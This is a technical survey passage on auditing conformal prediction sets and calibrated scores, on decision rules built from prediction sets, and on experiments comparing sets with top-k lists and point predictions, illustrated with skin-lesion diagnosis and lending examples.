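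Suppose half the photographs are sharp, with 98% coverage, and half are blurred, with 82%. Average coverage is 90%. We can forecast the chance that each set contains the correct label and score the forecasts by squared error. Forecasting 90% for every photograph gives an average score of 0.0900, while forecasting 98% for sharp photographs and 82% for blurred ones gives 0.0836. The difference is 0.0064, and its square root, 0.08, is the gap between each half's coverage and the 90% target.

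Braun and colleagues compared this method with older checks on simulated data with eight features, only one of which affected how hard a case was. Coverage was off by 9.8 percentage points on average. With 1,500 test cases, the second model estimated a gap of 9.1 points. A common check that sorts cases into clusters and averages their coverage gaps gave only 1.6 points, barely more than the 1.4 it gave for ideal sets with no gap. Another check, which looks for the worst slice of the data, flagged both the faulty sets and the ideal ones.

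The second model may find nothing because it is too weak, so a negative result does not prove that coverage is even. The method also requires the patients' photographs or records, which are harder for an outsider to get than a list of sets and diagnoses. An auditor who tests 40 groups separately at the 2.5% level should expect about one false alarm, so it is best to name the most important groups in advance and confirm any surprises on new cases.

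### Choosing after seeing the results

A designer can also make a tool look better by trying many versions and reporting only the most flattering one. If the designer chooses the nonconformity score that gives the shortest sets, or the best of many abstention cut-offs, the chosen version may have done well partly by luck, in which case it will miss more often on new patients. The designer can avoid this by fixing the whole method before the audit, using only cases that arrive afterwards, and starting a new log after any change.

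The guarantee also requires α, the permitted rate of misses, to be fixed before anyone looks at the sets. A designer may openly choose 80% coverage instead of 95% to get shorter sets. But suppose the tool calculates sets at several levels for each photograph and displays the highest level at which only one condition remains. The doctor might see "benign mole, 95%" for one patient and "wart, 80%" for the next, and the guarantee would not apply to either percentage. The auditor can test this display by counting the misses separately for each level shown.

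Choosing which sets to show can do even more damage. A clinic might show the doctor only the sets that rule out a benign mole, because those patients seem to need attention. Suppose 200 of 1,000 sets do so, and 50 of those 200 patients turn out to have benign moles. Coverage among the sets the doctor sees is then at most 75%, even if it is 90% across all 1,000. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) gives methods for controlling the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of misses among the reported sets.

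*Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (2026) explains that selection breaks exchangeability, because the new case has passed a filter that the calibration cases have not. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that one published correction for this did not provide the promised coverage for selected cases. To catch the problem, the auditor needs a numbered log of every case, including those for which the doctor saw no set, and a separate count of misses among the sets the doctor saw.

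### Abstaining on chosen people

A lender could avoid lending to certain people by having its system label them "too uncertain" and sending them through a review so long and demanding that many give up. Regulators might notice open rejections, but an audit of selective risk would not detect this tactic, because it counts only errors among the answers the system gives.

Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Confidential Guardian* that an institution can make a model report low confidence for people it has chosen, while the model's underlying predictions remain about as accurate as before. A check of overall accuracy would therefore also miss this manipulation.

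An auditor can detect the manipulation because the model is right much more often than its reported confidence implies. Suppose the auditor has records of 60 past borrowers of the kind that the lender keeps sending to review. The model reports 60% confidence for each, so about 36 of its predictions should be right. If 57 are right, that is 5.5 standard deviations more than expected, and the lender's uncertainty is not genuine.

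Rabanser and colleagues propose that an auditor run this kind of calibration test on a reference dataset with known outcomes. A dishonest lender could submit invented scores, or refuse access on the grounds that the model is a trade secret. The proposed safeguard therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The lender can prove that its actual model produced the scores and that the calibration error is below an agreed limit, without disclosing the model.

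The safeguard works only if the reference data include enough of the people affected, so the auditor has to suspect which groups those might be or collect very broad data. Models are often underconfident by accident, so a failed test doesn't prove bad intent. For large image models, the proofs still take a lot of computing. An easier first step is to compare answer rates between groups, which requires no outcome data. Differences may be innocent, because some groups' cases are harder to predict, but the auditor can use them to decide where to investigate further.

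An outsider can audit selective risk from the answers alone, but whether the tool was right to withhold an answer depends on the confidence score behind it. This is a reason not to treat abstention as an alternative to calibrated scores.

### Outcomes that never arrive

All these counts require the auditor to learn the true outcome, which often happens only for cases that someone acted on. A lender finds out whether approved applicants repay, but not whether rejected ones would have. A doctor sends worrying moles for biopsy and reassures the other patients, whose true diagnoses may never reach the log. If the tool's sets omit melanoma and this reassures the doctor, the most dangerous misses are the least likely to be counted.

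Suppose the tool claims 90% coverage for 1,000 photographs, and doctors are much more likely to order a biopsy when the photograph looks worrying.

| Photographs | Number | Biopsies | Misses found | Weight per biopsy | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying | 500 | 400 | 20 | 500/400 = 1.25 | 25 |
| Ordinary-looking | 500 | 50 | 10 | 500/50 = 10 | 100 |

The auditor sees 30 misses in 450 biopsies, or 93% coverage, so the tool seems to pass. But each biopsy of an ordinary-looking mole has to represent ten patients. After weighting, the estimate is 125 misses in 1,000 patients, or 87.5% coverage. This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about three percentage points, because it depends heavily on the 50 biopsies of ordinary-looking moles.

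*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) gives a more elaborate version that predicts how a model will perform at a new hospital. It uses weights to correct for missing outcomes and for differences between the two hospitals' patients, and combines them with a second model that predicts the size of the first model's errors. On intensive-care records, its estimates were closer to the true error than estimates that corrected for only one of the two problems.

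The correction depends on assumptions that the data can't fully test. Every kind of patient must have some chance of a biopsy, and the decision to order one must depend only on the record and chance. If a patient mentions that a mole has been bleeding, the doctor may order a biopsy without writing this down. The 50 patients with ordinary-looking moles who had biopsies are then not typical of the other 450, and weighting them by ten gives the wrong answer. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision makers, such as judges, who act on unrecorded information. For the loss functions it studies in that case, the data determine only a range for the result.

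That range can be very wide. Here the auditor knows that 420 sets contained the true condition and 30 did not, and knows nothing about the other 550. Without further assumptions, coverage could be anywhere from 42% to 97%.

A better solution is to collect outcomes for some cases chosen at random. The hospital could invite a random sample of the reassured patients for an examination, and a lender could approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise reject. This costs money and may raise ethical problems, but the auditor can learn more from a modest random sample than from many cases that doctors selected for their own reasons. While waiting for outcomes, the auditor can monitor set lengths. Bellotti and Zhao recommend this for credit scoring and patient survival, where outcomes may not be known for years.

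### Which kinds of dishonesty remain

An outsider who has a complete log, and outcomes for all cases or a random sample, can catch a manufacturer that substantially overstates its coverage or understates its selective risk before long. But counting errors and abstentions does little to show whether a manufacturer with a true stated frequency has padded its sets, whether the misses fall mostly on one group, or whether the tool abstains on patients it could serve. To check for these problems, the outsider also needs the scores, the patients' details and the withheld answers, which the manufacturer may be reluctant to hand over. A hospital could insist on access to them before it signs the contract.

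Even when outsiders have full access, a designer can still steer people somewhat. Two nonconformity scores can both give 90% coverage and sets of similar size, while one includes melanoma more often. A designer who knows that doctors order more biopsies when they see melanoma listed could choose that score to increase biopsies, much as a designer might inflate a confidence score to make people follow it. The coverage claim would be true and every set would follow the declared rule, so an outsider could not discover the designer's motive by comparing the sets with outcomes.

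## How a person can turn a prediction set into a decision

The telehealth doctor has to decide whether to, say, refer the patient to a specialist or send reassurance. Coverage alone doesn't settle that choice, because leaving out a melanoma lowers coverage no more than leaving out a wart. Hullman and colleagues therefore judge a display by how much it could improve decisions, and then consider how people might use a prediction set.

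### What a display is worth

In their framework, a decision problem consists of the possible states of the world (here, the patient's true condition), the available actions, and a loss for each combination of action and state. The display is a signal about the state. An ideal user knows how often each signal has accompanied each state, works out the probabilities from the signal on screen, and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. Then

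value of a display = expected loss without it − expected loss with it.

For the skin tool, let the loss be 10 for dismissing a patient with melanoma, 5 for referring a patient without it, and 0 otherwise. This assumes for simplicity that only melanoma needs a specialist. If the probability of melanoma is p, referral has the lower expected loss when 5(1 − p) is less than 10p, that is, when p is above one third.

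Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have melanoma, and each missed melanoma counts as a loss of 10 and each needless referral as a loss of 5. A doctor with no display should dismiss everyone, for a total loss of 500. Now suppose a tool's prediction sets include melanoma for 100 patients, 45 of whom have it. If the doctor refers only those 100, there are 55 needless referrals and five missed melanomas, for a total loss of 325. The display therefore reduces the total loss by 175, or 0.175 per patient.

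A less precise tool might list melanoma for 150 patients, again including 45 of the 50 who have it. Referring all 150 would result in a total loss of 575, so the ideal user would go back to dismissing everyone. Both tools list melanoma for 90% of the patients who have it, but the second has no value for this decision because it never changes what the ideal user does.

Researchers more often measure how many final answers are right. Hullman and colleagues object that a good decision can turn out badly. For example, a doctor may act on features that usually indicate melanoma when the patient actually has psoriasis. Accuracy also counts all errors equally, even though some are worse than others.

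The framework measures a display's value for the decision at hand, but a display can also train people. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) had novices practise with one of three displays of predictions from an AI that was right about 94% of the time, then tested them without the AI. The display that best matched the AI's accuracy was not necessarily the best for teaching people to judge probabilities themselves.

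### Why a calibrated score is enough and a set is not

A doctor with calibrated scores can decide without knowing the tool's past record. The melanoma score for the telehealth photograph is 0.25. If the loss is 10 for a missed melanoma and 5 for an unnecessary referral, dismissing the patient has an expected loss of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 and referring has an expected loss of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75, so the doctor should dismiss. A colleague who sets the loss from a missed melanoma at 20 can use the same score. Dismissing then has an expected loss of 5, so the colleague should refer.

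*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) states a general result from the 1990s that, for anyone who wants the lowest expected loss, acting as if a calibrated forecast were correct is at least as good as any other rule based on the forecast alone. The result holds only if the whole list of scores is calibrated together.

Real scores are only roughly calibrated, and Hullman and colleagues note that the expected calibration error only loosely limits the resulting loss. An example in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) shows how loose the limit can be. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of photograph, one that always shows melanoma and one that never does. A tool that scores both at 0.500 is perfectly calibrated. If the scores change to 0.501 and 0.499, the calibration error rises to 0.499, but a doctor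 who takes the scores at face value will make the same decisions as before.

With the set "benign mole or melanoma", the doctor can't do this calculation, because the set doesn't show how likely each condition is. An ideal user could estimate this by counting the melanomas among all earlier photographs that produced exactly this set. But 20 conditions can form more than a million different sets, so most sets would have few or no earlier photographs to count. And a doctor who already knew the exact probability of each condition for any photograph would learn nothing from the set.

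Hullman and colleagues conclude that the best use of a prediction set is undefined for someone who only wants a low expected loss. They don't think this rules out sets, because people may not use probabilities ideally either. A doctor who rounds "benign mole, 55%" up to "benign mole" may forget about melanoma, which a set would still list.

### Four ways to use the same set

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) reports that some participants in an image-labelling experiment said they chose a label themselves and then checked whether the set contained it. Hullman and colleagues model this as a person who gives the conditions in a 90% set a total probability of 90%, gives the rest 10%, and otherwise keeps to prior beliefs. Suppose a 90% set contains benign mole and melanoma. A doctor who started at 60% for benign mole and 5% for melanoma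 would move to 83% and 7%, and would dismiss the patient. A doctor who started at 30% for each would move to 45% for each, and would refer the patient.

Other participants looked at the set first and used it to narrow their options. This saves attention, which matters when there are about 1,000 possible labels, as in that experiment. Hullman and colleagues also cite interviews with clinicians, who described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital. The telehealth doctor might look at the photograph again, only to tell a mole from a melanoma, and settle on a 40% chance of melanoma. Referral would then have the lower expected loss. But the doctor may stop looking for anything outside the set, and some systems don't accept an answer from outside it.

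A person might also treat every condition in the set as equally likely. That gives melanoma a probability of 50% and leads to a referral. But the result depends on how many other conditions the set contains. If it also contained seborrhoeic keratosis and wart, melanoma would drop to 25% and the doctor would dismiss the patient, even if the model's melanoma score were the same.

The most cautious option is to choose the action whose largest possible loss, across all the conditions in the set, is smallest. That loss is 10 for dismissal and 5 for referral, so the doctor refers the patient. This rule doesn't use probabilities, so melanoma counts just as much even if it barely made it into the set.

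| How the doctor decides | Assumed chance of melanoma | Loss if dismissed | Loss if referred | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the calibrated score | 25% | 2.5 | 3.75 | Dismiss |
| Checks own answer, starting at 5% for melanoma | 7% | 0.7 | 4.7 | Dismiss |
| Chooses within the set after a second look | 40% | 4 | 3 | Refer |
| Treats conditions in the set as equally likely | 50% | 5 | 2.5 | Refer |
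| Guards against the worst condition in the set | Not used | 10 at worst | 5 at worst | Refer |

If the score is calibrated and the doctor has nothing to add to it, dismissal is the better choice on average. Over 1,000 such patients, it would have a total loss of 2,500, compared with 3,750 for referral, but it would miss 250 melanomas. Anyone who finds this unacceptable probably thinks a missed melanoma is much more than twice as bad as a needless referral. If the loss for a missed melanoma were 100 instead of 10, every row of the table would lead to a referral. The choice of strategy therefore matters most when the losses from the two errors are fairly close.

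Hullman and colleagues suggest that experimenters compare people's decisions with the decisions each strategy would produce. Otherwise, an experiment may show that sets help at one level of coverage without showing why, and the result may not hold for a slightly different task.

### Reading the coverage rate as a fact about one set

A person using the first strategy assumes a 90% chance that one of the conditions on screen is correct, because the tool has 90% coverage. This mistakenly applies an average across many sets to a single set, as in the earlier John Smith example. Hullman and colleagues compare it to a common misreading of confidence intervals, the ranges that statisticians put around an estimate. Even researchers often think a particular 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

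A tool with 95% coverage might produce 700 singletons and 300 longer sets for 1,000 patients. The singletons could contain the correct answer 98% of the time and the longer sets 88% of the time, which gives 686 + 264 = 950 correct sets. A doctor who reads "95%" beside a longer set will put the chance of a miss at 5% when it is 12%. Showing the coverage measured for sets of each length would reduce this error.

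The misreading also makes a condition's absence from the set look more conclusive than it is. Under the simple method with a cut-off of 0.20, a condition scoring 0.19 is left out. The doctor may think the tool has ruled it out, but if the score is calibrated, the patient has a nearly one in five chance of having it.

### Sets for people who want to avoid bad outcomes

Guarding against the worst condition in the set seems crude, but Kiyani and colleagues proved that it is the best rule for a particular kind of cautious user. This user wants a limit on the loss for each patient, and the limits must hold for at least a share 1 − α of patients:

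P(loss ≤ limit) ≥ 1 − α.

Subject to this, the user wants the limits to be as low as possible on average. People in finance call this kind of goal value at risk.

Prediction sets suit decisions that need a limit on loss, because a set can be converted into such a limit and vice versa. If the sets have 90% coverage, a doctor can choose for each patient the action with the smallest worst-case loss within the set. The actual loss can't exceed that worst case when the set contains the true condition, so the limit holds for at least 90% of patients. Conversely, suppose a rule gives each patient an action and a loss limit, and the limit holds for at least 90% of patients. The conditions under which the action's loss would stay within the limit form a prediction set. This set contains the true condition exactly when the limit holds, so these sets also have at least 90% coverage.

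A cautious user of this kind therefore loses nothing by receiving a well-designed set instead of the full probabilities. *Certified Decisions* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for confidence sets, which are ranges of plausible values for an unknown quantity.

Kiyani and colleagues also considered a user who is given a set and knows only that its coverage is at least 1 − α. If α is below 0.5, guarding against the worst condition in the set gives the best result under the least favourable data consistent with that coverage.

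The goal's weakness is that it doesn't limit how bad the remaining outcomes can be. Suppose the target is 90% and 5% of patients have melanoma. A tool could dismiss every patient and set the limit on the loss at zero. That limit would hold for 95% of patients and could not be lower, so the tool would be optimal by this criterion even though it would miss every melanoma. A 99% target would prevent this, because the limit could then fail for at most 10 patients in 1,000, while 50 in 1,000 have melanoma.

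Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, address this weakness by going back to expected loss. They assume that the true condition could be anything consistent with the coverage, and prove that the worst expected loss from an action is

worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term counts only if the outside loss is larger. Raise the loss from a missed melanoma to 100, and take a patient whose 90% set contains only "benign mole". Guarding against the worst condition in the set leads to dismissal, since dismissing a mole has no loss. Under Wang and Dobriban's rule, dismissal scores 0 + 0.10 × 100 = 10 and referral scores 5, so the doctor refers.

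With these numbers, however, the doctor would refer every patient, because any 90% set without melanoma leaves up to a 10% chance of it. With 99% coverage, the score for dismissal would fall to 1 and the set could affect the decision. A designer should therefore consider the possible losses when choosing the coverage level. The mathematics also assumes at least 90% coverage for each patient, which no method can guarantee without further assumptions. In practice, Wang and Dobriban use average coverage and rely on experiments to show that the rule still helps.

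One of these experiments used chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four actions: no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further tests. With moderate losses, the two rules gave almost the same results when applied to the same standard conformal sets. When the researchers multiplied the losses for severe errors by ten, their full method nearly eliminated the worst mistakes, while the method of Kiyani and colleagues did much worse as the permitted miss rate rose. Acting directly on recalibrated scores gave about the same average loss as the new method, as expected from the theory of calibrated forecasts.

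A decision rule can do well on average even when its failures are concentrated in one action, such as surgery. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method whose guarantee holds separately for each action. The method requires exchangeable cases and a finite list of actions. It may be too cautious, because a rule that doesn't use prediction sets could sometimes do better.

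On the same X-ray collection with a 95% target, the newer method was the only one tested that met the target for every action. But its sets contained an average of 3.4 of the four diagnoses, compared with 3.3 for the earlier method. An automatic rule that uses the losses can work with sets this large, but a doctor reading them would learn very little about the diagnosis.

All these methods assume that the action doesn't affect the outcome being predicted. This is reasonable for a diagnosis, since a referral doesn't change whether a mole is cancerous, but not for recovery, which depends on the treatment chosen. For such cases, Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, build one set of possible outcomes for each action. The user picks the action whose worst outcome in its set is least bad. The guarantee covers the outcome of the action chosen this way.

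The experiments in these papers applied the rules by computer to simulated or existing data. They show what a user could gain by following the rules exactly, but not whether doctors would follow them or agree on the losses.

### When the doctor knows more than the model

Calibrated scores lose some of their advantage when the doctor has private information, such as a patient's remark that a mole has been bleeding. A score that is calibrated overall can be wrong for the patients the doctor is worried about. The best policy can also become hard to find. In the following example, 200 patients have melanoma scores of either 0.10 or 0.20, and the losses are again 10 for a missed melanoma and 5 for a needless referral.

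| Melanoma score | Doctor's own view | Patients | Melanomas | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Calm | 90 | 2 | Dismiss |
| 0.10 | Worried | 10 | 8 | Refer |
| 0.20 | Calm | 50 | 10 | Dismiss |
| 0.20 | Worried | 50 | 10 | Dismiss |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, and the doctor's worry is informative overall. When the score is 0.10, the doctor worries because of what the patient has said, which is not part of the model's input. When the score is 0.20, the doctor worries because of an irregular border in the photograph, which the score already reflects.

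The best policy is to refer only the worried cases that score 0.10, for a total loss of 230. Few doctors would think of doing this, because it means referring a worrying patient with a low score and dismissing an equally worrying one with a higher score. Referring all the worried cases gives a loss of 330, and dismissing everyone gives a loss of 300. Prediction sets don't avoid the problem. With the earlier cut-off of 0.20, they omit melanoma for all ten worried cases that score 0.10, so their coverage in that group is at most 20%.

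*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) considers yes-or-no outcomes and decisions, and a sensible user who never becomes less willing to act when either the model's confidence or their own goes up. It proves that in infinitely many possible situations, no user of this kind can reach the best policy, even with perfectly calibrated scores.

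The proposed remedy is to make the scores "human-aligned": if either the model's confidence or the person's rises and the other doesn't fall, the true probability doesn't fall either. A sensible user can then reach the best policy. One way to align the scores is to calibrate them separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the tool would first ask for the doctor's view, then replace the score of 0.10 with about 0.02 for a calm doctor and 0.80 for a worried one. This calibration requires past cases in which doctors recorded their confidence before seeing the tool's output.

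Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez checked the theory against existing data on the four kinds of judgment that Vodrahalli and colleagues had studied. People tended to become more confident as the AI's confidence rose, as the theory assumes. They did better than the AI by itself only when identifying cities, the task with the fewest violations of alignment. But the tasks also differed in other ways, so this was weak evidence that alignment was the cause.

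They then ran an experiment with 703 people, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in the three main groups. The researchers varied alignment by showing people a fair sample of the pile, one tilted away from the AI's estimate, or one tilted towards it. Alignment was poorest when the sample was tilted towards the AI's estimate.

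When people's first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to it. This may overstate the effect of alignment, because tilting the cards towards the AI's estimate also obscured the information that the AI lacked. People who saw the tilted cards therefore had less to contribute.

A fourth group provides a cleaner test because it saw cards tilted in the same way as the poorly aligned group, but with AI scores that the researchers had recalibrated for different levels of human confidence. The recalibration improved final guesses by only about two percentage points. The evidence for this improvement was strong for people whose first guess had been the best one and weak for the others. The recalibration had removed only part of the misalignment, so a more thorough version might help more.

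## Experiments comparing sets with point predictions and top-k lists

The decision rules in the previous section show what people could gain from a prediction set if they used it perfectly. Only experiments can show what people actually do with one, and the results depend on what the comparison group sees. That group might get no help, or it might get the model's top answer or a top-k list, with or without confidence scores. In the main experiments so far, people could choose any answer, including one outside the set. The researchers mostly measured accuracy, which treats all errors as equally bad.

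### Higher trust without higher accuracy

Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, had 30 online participants label 18 small pictures, each from one of 100 categories. Half saw the model's top answer for each picture, while the other half saw a set built with RAPS, the method that penalises long sets, with a 90% coverage target.

People shown prediction sets and people shown single answers were both right 76% of the time. But the people with sets found the model's predictions more useful (6.9 out of 10, compared with 5.4) and trusted the model more (8.0, compared with 5.9). For the hardest third of the pictures, usefulness ratings were 7.3 for sets and 5.3 for single answers, but accuracy was almost the same (66% and 64%).

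The experiment was too small to rule out a difference in accuracy. With 15 people per group, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the results are consistent with sets being up to seven points more or less accurate than single answers.

Babbar and colleagues' choice of pictures favoured the sets. They included six pictures for which the model's top answer was wrong but the set contained the right one, whereas in ordinary use some sets would also have missed the right answer. Cresswell and colleagues object that hand-picked pictures aren't exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to them.

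The extra trust is hard to interpret. People had some reason to trust the sets more, since the sets contained right answers that the single predictions lacked, but this didn't lead people to answer correctly more often. A hospital that chose the display its doctors said they trusted more would have picked the sets, with no evidence that diagnoses would improve.

The paper's abstract suggests that sets improve team performance over single answers, and *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites the paper as showing that sets can improve human accuracy, but the result of 76% in both groups supports neither claim.

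A second experiment with 60 people compared ordinary sets with a system that withheld its prediction for some pictures and showed shorter sets for the rest. Overall accuracy was 67% with ordinary sets and 76% with the new system. The researchers had again chosen the pictures to show the system's strengths. For 12 of the 15 pictures, both kinds of set contained the right answer and the new system's set was shorter. Accuracy on these was 81% with the ordinary sets and 88% with the shorter ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

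For the other three pictures, the ordinary sets did not contain the right answer and the new system showed nothing. People who saw the ordinary sets gave a wrong answer from the set 93% of the time. The overall figures imply that people who saw no set were right a little over a quarter of the time. Three pictures are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result suggests that people may rarely look outside a set even when it lacks the right answer.

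### Short sets against lists of three

The best evidence that sets help people comes from Cresswell and colleagues, who randomly assigned 450 online participants to one of three tasks and one of three displays, with 50 people in each combination. Participants got either no assistance, a top-3 list or a RAPS set.

In the object task, participants saw a household object from an awkward angle for 0.22 seconds and chose from 20 categories. In the emotion task, they labelled a Reddit comment with one of 10 emotions. In the name task, they sorted a name in a Wikipedia sentence into one of 20 categories, such as athlete or company. Each person did 20 practice examples and then classified 100 photographs or 50 texts. They had no time limit for answering, earned a bonus for accuracy and saw the correct answer after each response.

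The researchers first measured how often the top-3 list contained the right answer in past cases, then used that rate as the coverage target for the sets. The two displays were therefore about equally likely to contain the right answer. They differed mainly in that the length of the sets varied with the model's uncertainty, while the list always had three answers.

The researchers measured the differences in accuracy with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of scores within a group. If d is 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the better group outscores about 69% of the other group.

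| Task | Top-3 list over no help | Set over no help | Set over top-3 list | Accuracy of the model's top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 83% |
| Emotions | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 67% |
| Names | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91% |

People were more accurate with sets than with top-3 lists on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with sets and 55.4% with lists, a gain of 3.7 percentage points that corresponds to an effect size of 0.4. People also did better with top-3 lists than with no help on two of the tasks, but the difference on the object task could easily be due to chance.

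Cresswell and colleagues registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They later replaced a dataset that turned out to contain many non-English sentences, and used a simpler statistical test than planned. They also tested for a difference in accuracy in only one direction. Doubling the p-values to allow for both directions leaves all three comparisons between sets and lists below the usual 0.05 threshold, with the emotion task the closest to it at about 0.04.

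Sets had a less consistent effect on speed. People answered clearly faster with them on the name task, but not on the other two. A short list leaves fewer options to consider, but reading it takes time.

### What the lists of three left out

This trial shows that sets can be better than no help and better than fixed-length lists, but it did not compare them with the usual display, a point prediction with or without a confidence score.

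The top-3 list was also a weak baseline, because the researchers didn't show participants the model's scores or its ranking of the labels. The list contains the right answer 95% of the time, so someone who doesn't recognise an object and picks from the list at random will be right about 32% of the time. They would be right 83% of the time if they accepted the model's top answer, but they can't tell which answer that is from an unranked list.

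A set with only one label reveals the model's top answer, and sets improved accuracy most over the other displays in these cases. Part of their advantage over lists may therefore come from showing the model's best guess when the model's confidence is high. A point prediction would show the best guess every time, and adding a confidence score would show the model's confidence in it.

Two follow-up experiments with another 150 people support this explanation. The researchers reran the emotion task with the same model but a less well-tuned version of RAPS, which raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77 labels and produced fewer singletons. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. If the drop is real, the smaller number of singletons probably explains it, because people did about equally well with sets of the same length in both versions.

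The researchers repeated the object task with a weaker model, whose top answer was right only 61% of the time. People given sets did much better with the stronger model than with the weaker one, while people given top-3 lists gained less from the stronger model. This is probably because the stronger model produced more sets with a single answer.

People chose an answer from the set about as often as the sets contained the right one. On the emotion task, for example, the stated coverage was 92%, and people chose from the set 92% of the time. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying set lengths may help people judge when to trust a set. But the matching rates don't show that people chose outside the set when it lacked the right answer. Someone could reach the same 92% by accepting every set that lacked the right answer and rejecting only sets that contained it.

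The on-screen wording may also have encouraged the misreading of coverage discussed in the previous section. In the emotion task, Cresswell and colleagues introduced each set with "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", though they warn that longer sets may be right less often. Participants could learn this from the correct answers they saw after each response, but a telehealth doctor often won't get that feedback.

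### When the model does better alone

On the emotion and name tasks, the model's top answer was right more often than people in any of the groups. On emotions, people with sets were right 59% of the time, compared with 67% for the model alone. Sets improved people's decisions, but letting the model decide would have improved accuracy more.

People in all three groups beat the model on the object task. This may be partly because the researchers chose an object model that had not been trained on examples from the task's dataset. The emotion and name models had been trained on other examples from their tasks' datasets, so they could learn how the labellers tended to use the categories.

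The results may apply less well to medicine. Participants saw the same photograph or sentence as the model, so the trial didn't test whether people can combine a set with information the model lacks, as a doctor would. The trial showed that people sometimes make up for a model's weaknesses but can also adopt them. On a few kinds of object that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people with sets did worse than people with no help.

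### A thousand labels, with confidence scores

For *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues divided 600 online participants equally among four displays: no prediction, the model's top answer with its score, a top-10 list with scores, and a RAPS set with a 95% coverage target. The set listed labels in order of the model's confidence but didn't show the scores.

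Each person labelled 16 photographs from ImageNet, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. They could type a label, search a tree of categories or click on a predicted label to see related ones. Four photographs were ordinary, and the researchers had corrupted the other 12 with heavy blur, snow or frost, which made them out-of-distribution.

Overall accuracy was 41% with no prediction, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top-10 list and 66% with the set. Any prediction helped a lot, but the type of display made little difference. With 1,000 labels, part of the benefit probably came from showing people which labels existed. For example, someone may recognise a dog without knowing the name of its breed.

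The small overall advantage for sets came entirely from the corrupted photographs, where accuracy was 63% with sets and 59% with either the top answer or the top-10 list. On ordinary photographs, accuracy was 73% with sets, 74% with the top answer and 76% with the top-10 list.

The researchers also divided the photographs into easy and hard ones, then divided each group by whether the sets were shorter or longer. The table gives accuracy for the groups with the clearest comparisons. Its second column gives the average number of labels per set.

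| Photographs | Labels in the set | Top answer with score | Top-10 list with scores | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Corrupted, easy | 5 or 28 | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets | 91 | 41% | 30% | 51% |

Sets reduced people's accuracy on the easy corrupted photographs, even though the model's top answer was always right and appeared in all three displays. People who saw only that answer usually accepted it. Those who saw a set had to pick it out from several others, with no scores to show how much higher the model had scored it.

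On the hard corrupted photographs, the top answer was almost always wrong. The sets contained the right label 90% of the time, while the top-10 lists contained it 60% of the time in the group with shorter sets and only 20% in the group with longer ones. People did better with sets but still found the right label in only about half the cases, as might be expected when a set has 30 or 91 labels.

For the photographs with the longest sets, people were right 51% of the time with sets and 52% with no prediction, while the other two displays lowered accuracy. In the other group of hard, corrupted photographs, people with no prediction were right 24% of the time, and sets nearly doubled that. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when the set would be very long, it might sometimes be better to show no prediction.

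When the model's top answer was wrong for all the photographs in a group, people who saw it were right 17% of the time, compared with 24% for people who saw no prediction. This looks like overreliance, although the two uncertainty ranges overlap slightly.

### How the choice of photographs shaped the result

The overall figures depend on the mix of photographs, which the researchers deliberately balanced. Half were hard, half had longer sets for their difficulty level, and three-quarters were corrupted. This mix is good for comparing displays under different conditions, but 66% is not an estimate of how accurate people would be in ordinary use.

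Whether sets help people more than the top answer depends on the share of hard photographs. On hard corrupted photographs, people did about 19 percentage points better on average with sets than with the top answer, and on easy ones they did about 10 points worse. If fewer than about 35% of the corrupted photographs had been hard, people would have done better with the top answer. This model's top answer is wrong for about 18% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, so a balanced sample contains many more hard cases than a user would normally see.

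Most ordinary photographs would also produce nearly the same display either way. Before choosing photographs for the experiment, the researchers built sets for 25,000 ordinary ones, and 56% of these sets had at most one label. They sought out longer sets so that the displays would differ.

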